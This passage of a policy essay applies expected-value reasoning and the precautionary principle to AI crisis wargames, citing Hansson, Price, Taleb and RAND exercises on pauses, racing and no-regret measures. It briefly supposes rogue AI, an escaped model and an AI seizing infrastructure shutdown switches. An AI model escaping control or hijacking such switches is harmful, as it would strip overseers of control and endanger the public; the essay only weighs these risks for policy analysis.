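Take a danger that would cause a loss of 1,000, in any unit, and measures that would each avert half of it.

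| Cost of the measure | Probability the danger must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 500 | 100% |

A back channel to China might belong in the first row. To justify a measure with such a low cost, a reader who has seen a credible path to disaster may not need a careful estimate, only some reason to think the probability is above one in 500. Knowing that the path is possible isn't enough, since a possible path can have a one-in-a-million chance. In the last row, a measure costing 500 could break even only if the danger were certain.

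Any doubt about whether a measure works raises the probability of danger needed to justify it. If the measure would avert half of the loss when it worked, but had only a one in five chance of working, r would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The measure costing 1 would then need a probability above 1%, and the one costing 100 would not be worth taking at any probability. Recommending an option because it worked in a game amounts to using a value of r that the adjudicator supplied.

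Anyone who accepts the table's figures for the loss and the share averted, and still recommends the measure costing 100, is assuming that the danger has more than a 20% chance of happening. They may never mention a probability and may cite only a game in which the danger occurred. The game can't establish that probability, so the assumption must come from somewhere else. One simple way to reveal it is to ask for the lowest probability at which they would still recommend the measure.

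Some advocates of measures with serious drawbacks weigh those drawbacks against the danger of not acting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty and admits that it would give up the American lead in AI, could leak sensitive information through inspections, and would hurt industry and financial markets. It argues for accepting these drawbacks because racing to superintelligence "poses even greater risks". Critics can dispute that judgement more easily than they could if the proposal described only what might happen.

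The value of a measure that helps against several dangers depends on their combined probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rapid analysis of cyberattacks would halve a loss of 1,000 in each of three separate crises. The chance of an attack is 1% from a foreign state, 1% from terrorists, and 0.1% from a rogue AI. The analysis would be worth at most 0.5 for the rogue AI alone, but 10.5 for all three together. A government that considers rogue AI very improbable could therefore still have good reason to fund a measure that players asked for in a game about rogue AI.

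This explains much of the appeal of the no-regret options in RAND's exercises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a whole strategy of this kind, with measures to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes. But no-regret options still cost money, and a government could regret strengthening every power station in the country if the work cost more than the damage from all the attacks it was likely to prevent.

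### Arguments from mere possibility

With novel technologies, people may be unable to estimate p even roughly. The philosopher Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, used the debate about nanotechnology to examine how people argue in such cases. Someone who makes a "mere possibility argument" against a technology reasons that it can lead to a bad outcome, so people should not develop it. Enthusiasts argue the same way in favor of a technology when they say that we must develop it because it can cure diseases.

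Hansson accepts some such arguments. If a visitor to an arms factory is about to fire a newly made pistol at their own head for fun, "it can be loaded" is a good enough reason to stop, even though nobody has any reason to think that it is. In terms of the formula, the possible loss is a life, and the visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that deliver drugs inside the body, on the grounds that they might prove toxic years later. That argument is much weaker, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

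The main problem with arguing from a merely possible danger is that anyone can produce an unlimited number of such arguments. Almost any action could cause a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that someone happens to have raised, and against picking those that suit a view one already holds. AI crisis games encourage the first mistake, because players spend four hours on one designer's scenario and learn about one possible disaster in detail without considering others.

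One of Hansson's two tests, the test of alternative effects, is to check whether the same action could have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and as important. Robots the size of insects could be used for attacks, for example, but they could also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. Applying the test to RAND's findings reveals a problem with shutdown switches in robots and infrastructure. They might stop a rogue AI from using the machines, but an AI or a hacker that got control of the switches could turn off any system that had one. Players in two of the runs raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed such switches.

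The test of alternative causes is whether the outcome would be just as plausible without the action. Hansson applies it to the fear of a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology. Any useful new technology could create such a divide, so the fear is no reason to avoid nanotechnology in particular. The same test applies to the possibility that an AI race could end in war. A pause could also end in war if one country bombed another's secret data centre to enforce it. Unless someone can give a reason to think one route is more plausible than the other, the mere possibility of war is no reason to prefer either racing or pausing.

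Passing both tests does not make a danger probable. Hansson also mentions signs that a possible danger deserves attention, such as novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems in balance. A permanent, worldwide loss of control would be new and could have no such limits, unlike most disasters anyone could invent. An escaped model that engineers delete an hour later deserves much less attention on these grounds.

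### Precaution and the dangers on the other side

Many people reply that waiting for good probabilities is reckless when the possible loss is enormous. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This also follows from the formula. If the loss is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, a measure that costs 100 and averts half of it is justified at any probability above 0.02%.

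Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, as a very crude guide. The comparison is loose because an airline can survive an accident and learn from it, but it supports Price's point about the burden of proof. People who want to dismiss an extreme danger have to be very sure they are right, while those who want others to investigate it do not.

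This argument justifies taking a danger seriously, which usually requires little sacrifice, but it does not by itself justify a measure that requires a great deal. Price also considers the Pascal's mugging objection, that a large enough imagined disaster could justify forbidding almost anything. Price answers partly by relying on experts and partly by saying that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". This answer is reasonable, but it is a likelihood claim. Price's case for caution therefore rests on what experts think about probability, and a game that shows only that a disaster is possible could not replace their judgment.

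Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter rule that needs no estimate in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Under this rule, nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe harm to the public without near-certainty that it is safe. They are concerned with ruin, the total failure of a system. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can mislead here because ruin is irreversible and small risks build up when people keep taking them. For instance, a 1% risk of ruin each year adds up to about 63% over a century. They argue that genetically modified crops pose a risk of global harm, while the harm from nuclear energy is more limited and better understood.

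The legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies precaution to AI. It classes AI's threat to humanity as a risk whose very existence scientists dispute, but concludes that international law could, in theory, still require precautionary regulation. Under either approach, somebody has to decide which suspicions to take seriously. A game scenario can raise a suspicion, but so can a novel, and Hansson's point about the endless supply of possible disasters applies to both.

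Critics also argue that the precautionary principle defeats itself. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* describes their charge that weak versions are trivial, because hardly anyone thinks people must be certain of a danger before guarding against it, and that strong versions contradict themselves, because precautions can also do harm and the principle would then forbid them. Hansson, who does not generally side with the critics, co-wrote *Five charges against the precautionary principle* with Sandin, Peterson and others. That paper defends the principle against complaints that it is, for example, badly defined or absolutist. It argues that the principle is no vaguer than other decision-making principles and that people can make it more precise through use.

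The charge of incoherence is strongest against a rule that looks at one danger at a time. A pause in AI development might prevent a loss of control, but it might also drive research into secret projects or hand the lead to a government that ignores the agreement. To compare the dangers, let q be the probability that the pause itself causes a disaster and H the loss from that disaster. The pause is then worthwhile only if

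p × L × r > C + q × H.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pause causes a loss of 10 and would avert half of a loss of 1,000. If the pause did no other harm, the danger would need a probability above 2% to justify it. If the pause also had a 5% chance of starting a conflict with a loss of 400, its expected loss would rise from 10 to 30 and the required probability to 6%. With a 25% chance of such a conflict, the required probability would be 22%. Someone who regards both dangers as merely possible cannot tell which of these cases applies.

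Games can at least make the second danger harder to forget. Designers of a rogue AI scenario could also run one in which a pause is already in force and a rival has started a secret project, and ask the same officials to respond to both. If the officials wanted a measure in the first game but regretted it in the second, someone would need to estimate both dangers properly before recommending it.
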